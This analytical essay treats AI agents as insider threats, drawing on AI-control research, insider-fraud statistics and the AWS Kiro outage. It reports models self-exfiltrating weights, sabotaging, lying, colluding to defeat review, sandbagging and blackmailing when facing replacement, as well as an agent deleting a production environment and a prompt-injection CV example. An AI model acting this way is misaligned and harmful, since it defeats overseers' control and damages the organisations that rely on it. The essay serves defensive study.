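# AI models compared with malicious employees: which differences matter and where the comparison fails

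## Insiders, and how AI models came to be counted among them

Organisations have long had to guard against harm from people they trust, whom security specialists call insiders. An analyst might leak files, for example, or an engineer might sabotage a system. Companies now let AI models act on company systems through a command line, a code repository or an email account. A model that carries out multi-step work with such tools is called an agent, and a growing number of specialists argue that agents are insiders too. If they are right, decades of experience with untrustworthy staff become relevant to AI, though how much of it carries over depends on how closely a model resembles an employee.

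An outage at Amazon shows why the question has come up. In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS, its cloud-computing division, let a coding agent named Kiro deal with a problem in a live system. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to an anonymous source's account repeated by TechTarget. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees told the Financial Times for its February 2026 article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval for the change, though AWS would normally require it.

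Amazon disputed the story the next day. It said the event affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions. It blamed a misconfigured role, which it said could have led to the same problem with any developer tool. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

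A company that runs an ordinary script is trusting only the engineer who wrote it, because the script does what its author put there. According to the newspaper, Kiro chose the destructive step itself and carried it out with permissions that Amazon had meant for a person, so Amazon was trusting Kiro itself. Amazon's defence is partly fair, since narrower permissions would have prevented the outage. But specialists in human insiders would explain an employee's mistake in much the same way, and organisations devised the remedy of peer review for people.

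### What counts as an insider

The US government's standard definition comes from a policy that President Barack Obama issued for the executive branch in 2012, reproduced in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011). An insider is "any person with authorized access to any United States Government resource", and the insider threat is that such a person will use the access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the country's security. The National Insider Threat Task Force, drawn from several federal agencies, helps departments carry out the policy. Some agencies prefer the word "risk". The U.S. Department of Commerce, for example, defines insider risk in almost the same terms.

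The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises operators of critical infrastructure, has a wider definition for organisations in general. Its *Defining Insider Threats* defines an insider as anyone who has or once had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources, so a former engineer who remembers its weak points still counts. CISA's *Insider Threats 101* (2024) describes knowledge, the second route to harm, as "special understanding of an organization".

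Neither definition requires malice. CISA divides unintentional harm into negligence, such as repeatedly ignoring messages to install security updates, and accidents, such as mistyping an address and sending a sensitive document to a competitor. Intentional harm comes from people who want personal gain or have a grievance. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) rely on this breadth to argue that AI models already fit the concept.

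The word "person" is the obstacle to counting AI models as insiders. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a commentary for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by exploiting legitimate access for unauthorised purposes, or by intending to. Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer write that the definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". The change works less smoothly than they suggest, because betrayal is a strange word for a program that misread an instruction. The same change works better in the official definitions, which are based on access and harm and don't specify the insider's state of mind.

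With that change, an insider is a person or system with authorised access to an organisation's assets or special knowledge of how it works. Insider risk is the risk that an insider uses that access to do harm, on purpose or by mistake. The comparison with a malicious employee concerns deliberate harm. The AI counterpart of such an employee is the misaligned model, whose goals or behaviour depart from what its developer or deployer intended, and above all the scheming model, which hides its aims and acts strategically to advance them.

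### Guarding against outsiders and against insiders

Organisations use different methods to protect themselves from their staff and from the public. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, described this difference in *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* (2025).

Facebook has to assume that some of its users are hostile. It has too many users to watch individually, but each needs to do only a few things on the site. So its programmers build in rules that hold whatever a user does, even if nobody at the company notices an attack. For example, no text typed into the box for a new post should open a stranger's private messages. Shlegeris sometimes calls this kind of system, which aims to stay safe under any input, "manifestly safe".

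Facebook's engineers cannot do their jobs from behind such a barrier, because some of them administer the machines that hold the messages and others write the barrier's code. The company relies on other people to guard against them. A colleague reviews new code before it reaches systems with sensitive data, and several engineers must approve certain commands before they run. These checks take labour, but they are practical because there are far fewer engineers than users. Engineers also get less practice at beating the defences, since a company that catches one trying can dismiss them or call the police.

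Shlegeris presents these as the ends of a spectrum. Companies also have staff who investigate odd behaviour by outsiders, and they confine engineers to pre-approved commands where they can. Shlegeris argues that AI agents combine the difficult features of both ends. They need an engineer's wide access to do an engineer's work, and like users they outnumber the people who would have to check them. Later evidence supports the point about numbers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from the AI developer Anthropic of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work there at any one time in August 2026.

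The point about access is less certain. Shlegeris offered it as a guess, and several readers disputed it in replies. One argued that a person would quit a job that meant repeating one step a thousand times and asking permission each time, whereas an agent can request access to particular database rows, task by task, with little delay. On that view, companies give employees broad privileges partly to keep the work bearable, and they don't need to do the same for agents. This is a good argument that companies could limit agents' access more tightly, but the Kiro outage is a small piece of evidence that in practice they may not. The agent's default setting was to ask before acting, and it still ended up with a person's permissions.

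### Two rules, and the person they assume

When people check other people, they rely heavily on two rules, both of which are in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security controls.

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive process so that no one can complete it alone. According to NIST, its purpose is to "reduce the risk of malevolent activity without collusion". For example, the staff who grant access to a system should not also run the audits that would reveal its misuse. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* policy assigns development, testing, administration and IT security to different people. Under this rule, a dishonest employee needs an accomplice, and anyone the employee approaches may report the attempt.

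Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. NIST extends the rule to "processes acting on behalf of users", so it already covers AI agents as written. If the accounts of Amazon and its employees are combined, both least privilege and two-person approval had lapsed at AWS in December 2025, because the role had too much access and no second person had to approve the change.

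Both rules make misuse laborious rather than impossible, and how laborious depends on the insider. A database administrator who wants to falsify payments, for example, may have permissions that don't cover the payment software. The administrator would then have to learn an unfamiliar system, find a flaw in it, and avoid leaving traces in logs that other people keep, all while doing a full-time job in view of colleagues. Few people have the skill for every step, and those who do may lack the time or patience. Review by a colleague also depends on human limits, because the reviewer can keep up only if the person whose work is being reviewed works at something like a human pace. One of the readers who answered Shlegeris made a similar point about accidents: sign-off slows people down, and "it's hard to cause major damage when action is slow". The reader added that this protection should count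 for less with agents, because they act quickly.

Both rules are based on the unstated assumption that one insider has limited skill, time and attention. A company that applies the rules unchanged to an AI model makes the same assumption about the model.

### Means, motive and opportunity

A malicious insider needs the means to do harm, a motive, and an opportunity that the safeguards have left open. Computer crime researchers have classified the causes of insider attacks this way since at least the late 1990s, often using "capability" instead of "means". An accident requires no motive, so the Kiro outage could happen without any person or AI intending to harm AWS.

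METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used the same three headings in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Means covered the harmful actions that agents could take, motive covered whether they might attempt them, and opportunity covered whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards. The harm it assessed was a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents of early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against efforts to shut it down. It expected that to change substantially within months. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, but they could redact what they had shared,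 and any of them could have left the study without public notice, so the published findings depend partly on what the companies were willing to disclose.

The three headings of means, motive and opportunity help to locate a difference between a model and a person. Least privilege and separation of duties limit opportunity, and dismissal and prosecution affect motive. A lack of skill and time limits the imaginary database administrator's means, without any action by a security department.

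### How the comparison spread

AI safety researchers had usually aimed to make models trustworthy. From late 2023, Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research developed ways of getting useful work out of a model while assuming that it may be trying to subvert the people who use it. They named this approach AI control.

Security specialists came to the subject separately. In a January 2025 commentary, Martin and Mercer complained that people who protect organisations were mostly not thinking about AI, nor AI experts about insider risk. They thought the existing scheme for managing staff would transfer to AI: checks before an organisation grants trust, monitoring afterwards, and sound governance to support both. They also saw likenesses between human and AI insiders, since both make mistakes, both can be manipulated, and nobody can read the behaviour of either directly from its underlying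 machinery. The main difference they named was that most AI systems have little power to act on physical objects. They had little real-world evidence, and the only case they described was one robot's "kidnapping" of twelve others. They still predicted that AI insiders would be harder to catch than human ones, because models can absorb more information and are better at spotting patterns in it, and they cited research that had found some existing models capable of scheming.

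Later that year, Shlegeris still found that security staff at AI companies pictured agents as outsiders to be kept behind small, locked-down interfaces. Google DeepMind took a different view in its AI Control Roadmap, a plan published on 18 June 2026 for securing the agents that Google uses internally. Shah and Flynn (2026) explain in *Securing the future of AI agents* that the roadmap treats untrusted agents as potential "insider threats", much as a company would treat a rogue employee who can already get into the office. To list what such an agent might try, the roadmap's developers started from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of tactics that real attackers have used.

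DeepMind adopted this as a planning assumption. The company does not think truly dangerous agents exist yet, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents*, and most of the incidents its monitoring had flagged came from misunderstanding or overeagerness.

Government guidance has moved more slowly. In September 2026, CISA revised its main guide to insider threats for the first time in six years and added material on people who use AI to deceive employees. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) points out that the guide does not cover AI agents as insiders in their own right, although several of the security executives SecureWorld consulted consider such agents the more pressing problem.

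Counting a model as an insider brings it under the existing rules, but those rules are based on human limits that a model may not share. A model works fast and has some command of many specialisms that a company would normally have to hire separately. It can work without rest, keep a great deal of text in view at once and recall it accurately, and read through an entire codebase, of which most engineers know only their own part.

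## Three views of the comparison

Specialists disagree about how far the comparison between an AI model and a malicious employee holds. Some think a model with access to company systems is an insider like any other, and that organisations should extend their existing precautions to it. Several AI safety researchers think a model is harder to guard against than a person. Critics think the comparison misleads, either because a model is closer to a tool or because organisations don't have to give it an employee's access. The disagreement is easy to miss because all sides recommend many of the same safeguards.

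### An insider like any other

In June 2026, Pistillo and colleagues made the most direct case for treating models as ordinary insiders, in a memorandum to the US government from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, and the AI Policy Network. They argue that models now meet two conditions from the official definitions: they have authorised access to something valuable, and their actions can damage national security, on purpose or not.

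The evidence on access is strong. The Department of War has put models on classified networks. More than 1.3 million people have used its GenAI.mil service, and staff can use it to build agents that work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. The National Security Agency reportedly uses models to look for exploitable flaws in computer systems, so a model may gain an insider's knowledge of where defences are weak. For comparison, the memorandum lists human insiders such as Terry Childs, an engineer with legitimate control of San Francisco's city network who locked the city out of parts of it.

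The evidence on harmful acts comes mostly from experiments. Researchers have seen models report information to outsiders without telling their users, tamper with work, and try to copy out their own weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. In their memorandum, Pistillo and colleagues describe each behaviour in the government's terms. A covert report would be a leak if it contained classified information, and copying the weights could be theft of government property. Models have also lied about their actions and secretly tried to use prohibited tools, which would help them widen or hide other harm. Even a well-behaved model can disclose information by mistake, which officials call a "spill". Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people.

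That phrase is stronger than the two steps justify. They show that a model can do the same kinds of damage as an employee by the same route. They don't establish how likely the damage is, or whether precautions that work on people would work on a model. Pistillo and colleagues caution that behaviour in adversarial tests may not recur in real use, but they also suggest that the risk from models may currently be higher, because government programmes were written for people and may not cover anything else. The weaker conclusion is enough for their practical purpose, because a department deciding whether to include models in its insider-risk programme needs to know that models could leak or sabotage, and can find out later how often they do.

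In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) examine, measure by measure, whether existing measures against human insiders could apply to AI. They begin with six variables that distinguish cases of human insiders: how deliberate the insider was, how far an outsider directed the harm, how well the insider hid it, when the insider turned, how much access the insider had, and how competent the insider was. They think all six variables make sense for AI, and they add vulnerability to manipulation, the ability to act on physical objects, and accountability.

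Timing shows how the taxonomy works. Most known human insiders turn against their organisation after they join, and only a few join with hostile plans. Likewise, a model can arrive with a hidden flaw, or its behaviour can change after deployment because of new data or well-meant edits to its instructions. People also sometimes turn just before they leave. Martin and Mercer at first saw no counterpart to this in models, since they thought impending retirement was unlikely to make a model hostile. Their revised version, *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), drops that passage and mentions a test, which they call contrived, in which a model facing replacement chose to blackmail its user.

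They then set the standard measures of personnel security beside measures for AI. The table below gives a selection.

| Stage | For people | For AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Before the organisation grants trust | Checks on identity, qualifications and criminal record; security interview; psychometric tests | Evaluation before deployment; model cards; reputation; review of training data; psychometric tests |
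| After it grants access | Access controls; automated monitoring; reporting channels; disciplinary sanctions; exit procedures | Access controls; automated monitoring; reporting channels; decommissioning |
| Across the organisation | Governance; leadership; incentives; security culture | The same |

The entries for people and AI match more closely in some rows of the table than in others. All twelve entries that Martin and Mercer list for the organisation as a whole are identical for both. Most of them describe the employer, so they would match for almost any kind of insider. After an organisation has granted access, only exit procedures lack a counterpart. The fit is worst before access is granted, when an employer examines the individual. Martin and Mercer concede that none of the usual checks on a job applicant maps directly onto a model, and they offer analogies instead. A model card,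 the document in which a developer describes a model's purpose and test results, could serve as a CV. A body such as the UK AI Security Institute could keep something like a criminal record for models. The country and company that produced a model might stand in for nationality and education. The table therefore supports the view better for measures that restrict or record what an insider does than for measures that try to establish who the insider is.

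Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, reached a similar conclusion without making any claim about models' motives. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) points out that engineers can trace conventional software's behaviour to particular code but cannot trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights. Companies let models act on critical systems anyway. He recommends treating models as insider risks, not because they are "necessarily malicious", but because any capable actor with important access can make a mistake or fall under someone else's control. Companies already manage such actors by establishing who each one is, limiting its access, logging its actions and containing the damage it could cause. According to *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026), Nadella told a Sydney audience in November 2026 that every agent,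 like an employee, needs an identity, permissions and an audit trail.

Nadella has a commercial interest in the idea. Nine days after the essay appeared, *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reported on Microsoft products built around the idea. The argument is still the hardest of the three to refute because it depends only on models being fallible, so even someone who regards scheming models as science fiction can accept all of it.

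Nadella, however, recommends stricter controls than most companies apply to their staff. Nadella says a company should assume from the start that a model is compromised, keep a tamper-proof record of every meaningful action, and ensure that an authorised person can stop the model mid-task. Fixed rules outside the model should control what it can reach. Although Nadella classes models as an insider risk, many of these defences come from the other end of Shlegeris's spectrum and resemble the way Facebook protects itself from its users. They work only if a company can write down in advance what an agent may do.

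### A harder insider

Shlegeris's *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* argues that AI agents have the wide access of insiders and are as numerous as outsiders. The problem is new only if both are true. If agents were few, people could review their work as they review a colleague's, and if agents needed only narrow access, fixed rules could confine them.

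Shlegeris also thinks that companies have advantages over their agents. *What's worse, spies or schemers?*, which he and Julian Stastny wrote for Redwood Research in July 2025, compares scheming models with employees who secretly work against an AI company. Such an employee might steal a model's weights, use the model to plan a coup, or give it a hidden loyalty. A scheming model might copy out its own weights, or train its successor to share its aims. Shlegeris and Stastny list seven differences, roughly in order of importance.

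| Rank | Difference | Harder to guard against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scheming models might all be colluding | Model |
| 2 | Spies spend much of their time unobserved | Spy |
| 3 | A company can probably set traps for a model more easily | Spy |
| 4 | Catching a model once may help far more than catching one spy | Spy |
| 5 | Models will probably take many more actions | Model |
| 6 | Spies can act in the physical world | Spy |
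| 7 | Models might have superhuman abilities that nobody knows about | Model |

Collusion comes first because it weakens review. It is very unlikely that even a tenth of a company's staff are spies, so a reviewer chosen at random is probably honest. But a model that is scheming in one setting may well be scheming in others, so a second copy checking the first one's work may let sabotage through. Separation of duties would then no longer provide its usual safeguard, which is that a needed accomplice might refuse. One reader of Shlegeris's earlier essay observed that an accountant and an electrician would struggle to agree on a plan to cheat their employer, but would find it much easier if they shared a brain.

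The advantages of human spies come largely from having a life outside work. They can meet a handler, use an unmonitored connection to read about attacks, and experiment on the company's public products. They can also prepare the most suspicious part of an attack elsewhere, for example by publishing an infected software package that the company will later install. A company has much more control over what a model reads, and it can keep copies from communicating. It can also erase a model's memory after a staged temptation and try a variation, which no employer can do to a person. Redwood Research notes, however, that human spies may have to communicate with their handlers, so investigators may be able to provoke the spies into more blatant acts.

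The fourth difference, like the first, comes from the similarity between copies of a model. That similarity makes them poor reviewers of each other, but it also makes catching one more useful. Exposing one spy does little to expose the others, and the spy's government can deny everything. A company that catches a model scheming can run further experiments on it, and the results are evidence about every copy.

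A model that does a large volume of work can hide a few catastrophic actions among many harmless ones, or spread its sabotage over many small failures. Shlegeris and Stastny worry about superhuman ability mainly because it could be secret. A company has a fair idea of what people can do, but a model might deliberately underperform in tests, and defenders would then fail to anticipate its methods. One possible hidden ability is coordinating with other copies without communicating, which would make collusion worse. Superhuman ability is ranked last, but it could therefore worsen collusion, which is ranked first, and anyone who expects models to keep improving has a reason to rank it higher.

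Four of the seven differences make the spy harder to guard against, but Shlegeris and Stastny judge that a scheming model, if there is one, is the more serious problem. That judgement must depend heavily on collusion, though they give no figure for how much worse collusion makes things.

The ranking applies to an AI company, which trains the model and holds its weights. A bank that rents access to a model over the internet is less able to inspect it after an incident or to train it on false information as a trap, so some of the advantages that Shlegeris and Stastny credit to the defender would shrink. The ranking also uses a spy as the human in the comparison. An employee with a grievance and no foreign government behind them has fewer resources, so a scheming model is more dangerous relative to that employee than the ranking suggests.

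The ranking also assumes that the spy or the scheming model is present and attempts harm. Shlegeris and Stastny offer only rough guesses, each with a question mark, for the period before AI makes human workers obsolete. They give an 80% chance that foreign governments will try to steal the technology and a 25% chance that models will scheme. If those figures are right, a scheming model would have to be about three times as dangerous as a spy for the two threats to be equal overall. Shlegeris and Stastny also think that a company that relies heavily on untrusted models might replace the risk from spies with a huge risk from scheming.

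### Why the comparison may mislead

The simplest objection is that a model is not the kind of thing that can be disloyal. In reply to Shlegeris, a commenter called hmartyb wrote that AI is a tool that a human administrator controls, like a script or a macro, and that calling it an insider shows a lack of experience in IT. Speakers at Black Hat, a security conference, made a similar objection in August 2026. SC Media quotes one of them, McDaniel, as complaining, "We are anthropomorphizing these bits of math." McDaniel's practical concern was that companies give agents digital keys, just as they give people passwords, without checking what the agent is trying to do.

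"Tool" is an inadequate description of current agents, because an agent such as Kiro can take steps that no engineer programmed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who study the limits of AI, make a better version of the objection in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that AI systems will become steadily more capable, but dispute that thinking of them as humanlike makes anyone safer.

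Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a model that should refuse to help criminals. No single step in a fraud has to look criminal, since a persuasive email may be meant for marketing or theft. Someone who thinks of the model as a trusted colleague will want it to judge each request, and will have to give it a lot of information about the user and the circumstances. That violates the principle of least privilege and creates a new store of personal data that could be stolen. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather treat the model as a component that may fail, and surround it with automatic cut-offs, monitoring, narrow access and actions that people can reverse. They reject human approval of every step, because the human either slows the system until a less safe competitor replaces it or starts approving steps without checking them.

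These are close to Nadella's controls, although Nadella reached them by calling the model an insider. That label has more effect on how seriously one takes deliberate harm by the model itself. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research could show the risk was zero all along. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was always either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. This definition doesn't determine how large the estimate should be in the meantime, so someone could accept it and still give scheming the 25% that Shlegeris and Stastny suggest.

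Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger argument is that organisations give a system important jobs only after it has proved itself in minor ones. A robot that robbed a shop because its owner wanted paperclips quickly would not get that far. A scheming model is an exception, since it would behave well in the minor jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem, that developers already test for it, and that defenders can examine a model's internals. Their argument also depends on organisations extending trust in stages, and there is some evidence against this. Pistillo and colleagues report that sensitive government uses of AI accelerated sharply within six months.

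A separate objection concerns honest mistakes, which official definitions of insider risk include. People have designed safeguards around the mistakes that people make. Casinos rotate their dealers because attention fades, and hospital staff count instruments after surgery. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that such safeguards fit AI badly. People's mistakes cluster at the edge of their knowledge, where they often admit to being unsure. A language model makes mistakes on easy and hard subjects alike, and states them as confidently as its correct answers. A reviewer who reads the difficult part of a colleague's work closely and skims the rest would therefore miss more errors if a model had done the work. Schneier and Sanders were writing in January 2025, and newer models may err less randomly. They also found similarities between models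 and people, such as that rewording a question can change the answers of both.

### A deputy who obeys strangers

The most specific objection comes from a weakness called prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stretch of text. Suppose a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and one applicant hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. The model may do so, even though the applicant has no access to the recruiter's system beyond submitting a CV.

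Databases once had a similar flaw. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers fixed this by separating commands from data, so that the database never executes what a visitor types. A language model has no such separation, because it treats everything it is given as text from which to predict the next fragment. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C therefore doubts that the weakness will ever be completely cured. The article recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf.

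In such a case the malice comes from outside the organisation, not from the model, so testing the model's loyalty in advance would reveal nothing wrong. Defenders of the comparison can answer that employees also fall for fraudulent emails, that the official definitions cover people who do harm unwittingly, and that Martin and Mercer include external influence in their taxonomy. A tricked deputy fits the category of insider but not the image of a malicious employee, which directs attention to the model's motives when it is more useful to ask whose text the model has been reading.

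The remedy proposed for models is very different from how employers treat staff. David C repeats a rule from a discussion on social media that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. An agent reading emails from the public would then have only the access of a member of the public. A payroll clerk can usually tell a letter from an order, so no employer removes the clerk's access whenever the clerk opens a letter.

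### How much access an agent needs

According to The Record, that rule's author admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Shlegeris's argument depends on how severe that limitation is, because it assumes that useful work requires wide access.

Several readers of Shlegeris's essay thought that companies do not have to give AI agents broad access to benefit from them. One noted that an agent will put up with asking permission for each step, and also described how a company could divide the work. Some agents would write code in an isolated environment, others would review it, and others would guard sensitive data and release it only for a good reason. Another reader guessed that a company could get at least 80% of the benefit with no more than 20% of the access. Most companies already refuse to give human developers full control of live systems, even though developers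 would deliver features faster with it.

Using many copies of one model gives a company another reason to keep roles narrow. A company that dismisses one careless developer out of a hundred loses 1% of its developers. But if it has a hundred copies of a model in identical roles and one does something bad, any correction to the model affects them all. The reader who made this comparison expected companies to have an even stronger incentive to specialise agents than to specialise staff.

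Shlegeris, by contrast, guesses that an engineer's work requires access too wide for fixed rules to cover. A sympathetic reader added that companies would grant this access because wherever they withhold it from their agents, a person has to step in and becomes a bottleneck. The same reader thought that roles could be divided, but that an agent that handles a whole task would be cheaper, easier to build and probably better at the work.

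Martin and Mercer lend some support for a different reason. They expect AI insiders to have access to more information, on average, than human ones, because organisations choose AI for its ability to process large volumes of data quickly. They also describe a model persuading a manager to widen its access by claiming that it cannot do its job otherwise. This is a problem for the proposal that agents should request each permission separately. A person who has to answer a thousand requests a day is likely to approve them without proper review, which *AI as Normal Technology* warns about. If software answers them, someone must first write rules for which requests to grant, and Shlegeris doubts that such rules can cover an engineer's work.

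A project at Google provides some evidence for the advocates of narrow access. In May 2026 a few dozen agents with specialised roles, including a separate agent to detect cheating, built an operating system for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the project in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, and count it among the mounting evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no help. Dividing the roles did not prevent the agents from finishing a large job. But the instructions ran to many thousands of lines, so much of the planning may have been done before the agents started. Building a new operating system also requires no access to customers' records or live services. Engineers who maintain a running business need both, and the project does not show whether narrow permissions would be enough for them.

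The dispute is partly about how much access the work requires and partly about how much companies will choose to give. The readers make a good case that an agent could do a great deal with little access. Their case that companies will give agents so little is weaker, because it relies on the habits companies developed with human developers, and the Kiro outage suggests those habits can lapse.

### What would settle the disagreement

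Several of these disputes depend on facts that experiments or experience could establish, such as whether copies of a model protect each other. If a copy reported another copy's sabotage as reliably as an honest colleague would, the top difference in Shlegeris and Stastny's ranking would disappear. Four of the remaining six differences make the human harder to guard against, so the argument that the model is the worse insider would then depend on the other two, its volume of work and its hidden abilities.

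Another open question is how far a company can narrow an agent's permissions before the agent stops being worth using. A company could test this by having agents do the same maintenance work under progressively tighter limits and recording what fails. If little fails, fixed rules can provide most of the protection, and the insider comparison matters much less. If the agents become useless, companies will face the combination that Shlegeris described.

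The source of the harm also matters. Investigators could sort real incidents by whether a model misunderstood its task, followed instructions injected by a stranger or pursued an aim of its own. A record made up almost entirely of misunderstandings and injected instructions would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view and Nadella's argument equally well. Even a few clear cases of a model secretly pursuing its own aims would strongly support Shlegeris and Stastny's view, because one copy's behaviour is evidence of how the others would behave.

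The remaining question is how much a model gains from lacking a person's limits. Pistillo and colleagues can leave this question aside, but it matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether two-person approval or narrow permissions will restrain a model as effectively as they restrain an employee. The answer depends partly on the model and partly on how much those rules, rather than ordinary human limits, restrain an employee.

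## What limits a human insider

Skill and stamina make a model more dangerous than an employee only if a lack of them has limited the harm employees do. Perhaps dishonest staff have usually known enough to do the harm they wanted, but narrow access, fear of detection or the need for an accomplice held them back. The best evidence is on fraud, particularly in banks, where losses are easy to measure and culprits often end up in court.

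### Fraud that took little skill

In the early 2000s the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, studied insiders who had misused computer systems. *Insider Threat Study* (Randazzo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2004) examined 23 incidents in banking and finance between 1996 and 2002, involving 26 insiders. In 87% of the incidents, the insiders used simple, legitimate commands. For example, two credit union employees took money to improve people's credit histories, using their ordinary permission to edit the records. Insiders used a script or program in only 9% of incidents, and at least 39% of the insiders did not know what technical security measures their employer had.

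CERT and the Secret Service later studied a larger sample from the same sector. In *Insider Threat Study*, Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues (2012) analysed 80 cases from 2005 onwards, 67 involving insiders and 13 involving only outsiders. In 71% of the 80 cases, the culprit used a system in the normal way or got round a procedure without any technical method. Some insiders hid their transfers by altering bank statements and delivering them to the customer by hand. Only six culprits held technical jobs, and four of them needed no technical method either. Cummings and colleagues looked for frauds that involved information technology and left out simple thefts from cash drawers, so one might expect their sample to favour technical crimes.

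The frauds did not require much stamina either. In the 47 insider cases with usable dates, almost 32 months passed on average before anyone detected the fraud. The frauds that lasted at least 32 months involved an average of 58 thefts, or fewer than two a month, excluding one case with 756. One accountant added an invented employee to the payroll of her supervisor's other business and paid herself through it for six years. After she had added the employee, each theft took little more work than running the ordinary payroll.

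### Seniority and accomplices

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly surveys its members about people who steal from the organisations they work for. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $104,000, and the median fraud lasted 12 months. The table shows how both figures varied with the culprit's position and the number of people involved.

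| Who committed the fraud | Median loss | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | $475,000 | 23 months |
| One person | $55,000 | 12 months |
| Two people | $125,000 | 12 months |
| Three or more people | $324,000 | 12 months |

Senior employees stole more and went undetected for longer. Cummings and colleagues found the same pattern in finance, where managers' frauds lasted 33 months on average and other employees' frauds lasted 18. They suggest that managers took advantage of better access to information and looser supervision.

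Senior staff may also be more skilled, so we can't use seniority alone to separate the effects of skill and access. The same is true of education. ACFE found a median loss of $234,000 when the culprit had a postgraduate degree and $55,000 when the culprit had no education beyond high school. It plausibly attributes the difference to the roles and resources that educated people have, but the figures would look much the same if the reason were that educated people are better at fraud.

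Losses by occupation suggest, at most, that access to money can make up for a lack of technical skill. Among the non-managers whom Cummings and colleagues studied, accountants caused an average loss of $472,096 and technical staff $104,430. The technical staff presumably knew more about computers, but the accountants could move money and were often the only people checking the accounts. But these averages cover only six accountants and four technical employees, and in ACFE's much larger sample the median losses were close, at $164,000 for accounting staff and $150,000 for IT staff.

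Frauds committed by groups caused larger losses but didn't last any longer. Three or more people cost their victim about $27,000 a month, compared with $4,600 for someone acting alone. ACFE thinks this is partly because people working together can get round controls, as one would expect where an organisation relies on separation of duties. But for pairs, much of the difference comes from there being two people, since their median loss works out at $62,500 each, only slightly more than a lone culprit's. The type of crime also matters, because bribery needs someone to pay the bribe, and ACFE counts vendors and customers as accomplices.

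Sources differ on how often insiders need help. Two or more people took part in 49% of ACFE's cases. Cummings and colleagues found collusion in only 16% of theirs, so most of the bank insiders they studied managed without an accomplice. Only one of their cases involved an insider colluding with a colleague. Geography may explain some of the difference, since their cases were American and ACFE found collusion least common in Western Europe and in the United States and Canada.

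In roughly half the cases ACFE's respondents described, the insider didn't need to be clever, because safeguards were either missing or easy for someone with authority to set aside. Respondents named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness in a third of cases, and someone overriding existing controls in another 19%.

### How long an insider lasts

Containment time, the time from the start of a harmful act until someone detects and stops it, limits how much an insider can do. Losses rise steeply as it increases. In ACFE's data, the median loss was $40,000 for frauds that lasted six months or less, $100,000 for those that lasted seven to twelve months, and $1,115,000 for the few that lasted more than five years. These figures apply only to people working at a human pace, because a faster insider could do the same damage in less time.

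Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) reports a much shorter time. Organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident, down from 81 in 2024, and contained only 13% of incidents in under 30 days. The institute interviewed 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organisations, all of which had suffered at least one significant insider incident. DTEX, which sells software for managing insider risk, sponsored the survey.

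The 67-day average is a poor guide to how long a malicious employee can operate before being stopped. Careless staff caused 53% of the incidents and outsiders with stolen credentials another 20%, which leaves 27% for malicious insiders. Careless employees usually have no reason to hide their mistakes. The institute may also count from the discovery of the harmful act rather than from the act itself, in which case the average leaves out the months in which a fraud goes unnoticed. DTEX also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells products that promise faster containment. The fraud studies are therefore better evidence about people who deliberately conceal their actions.

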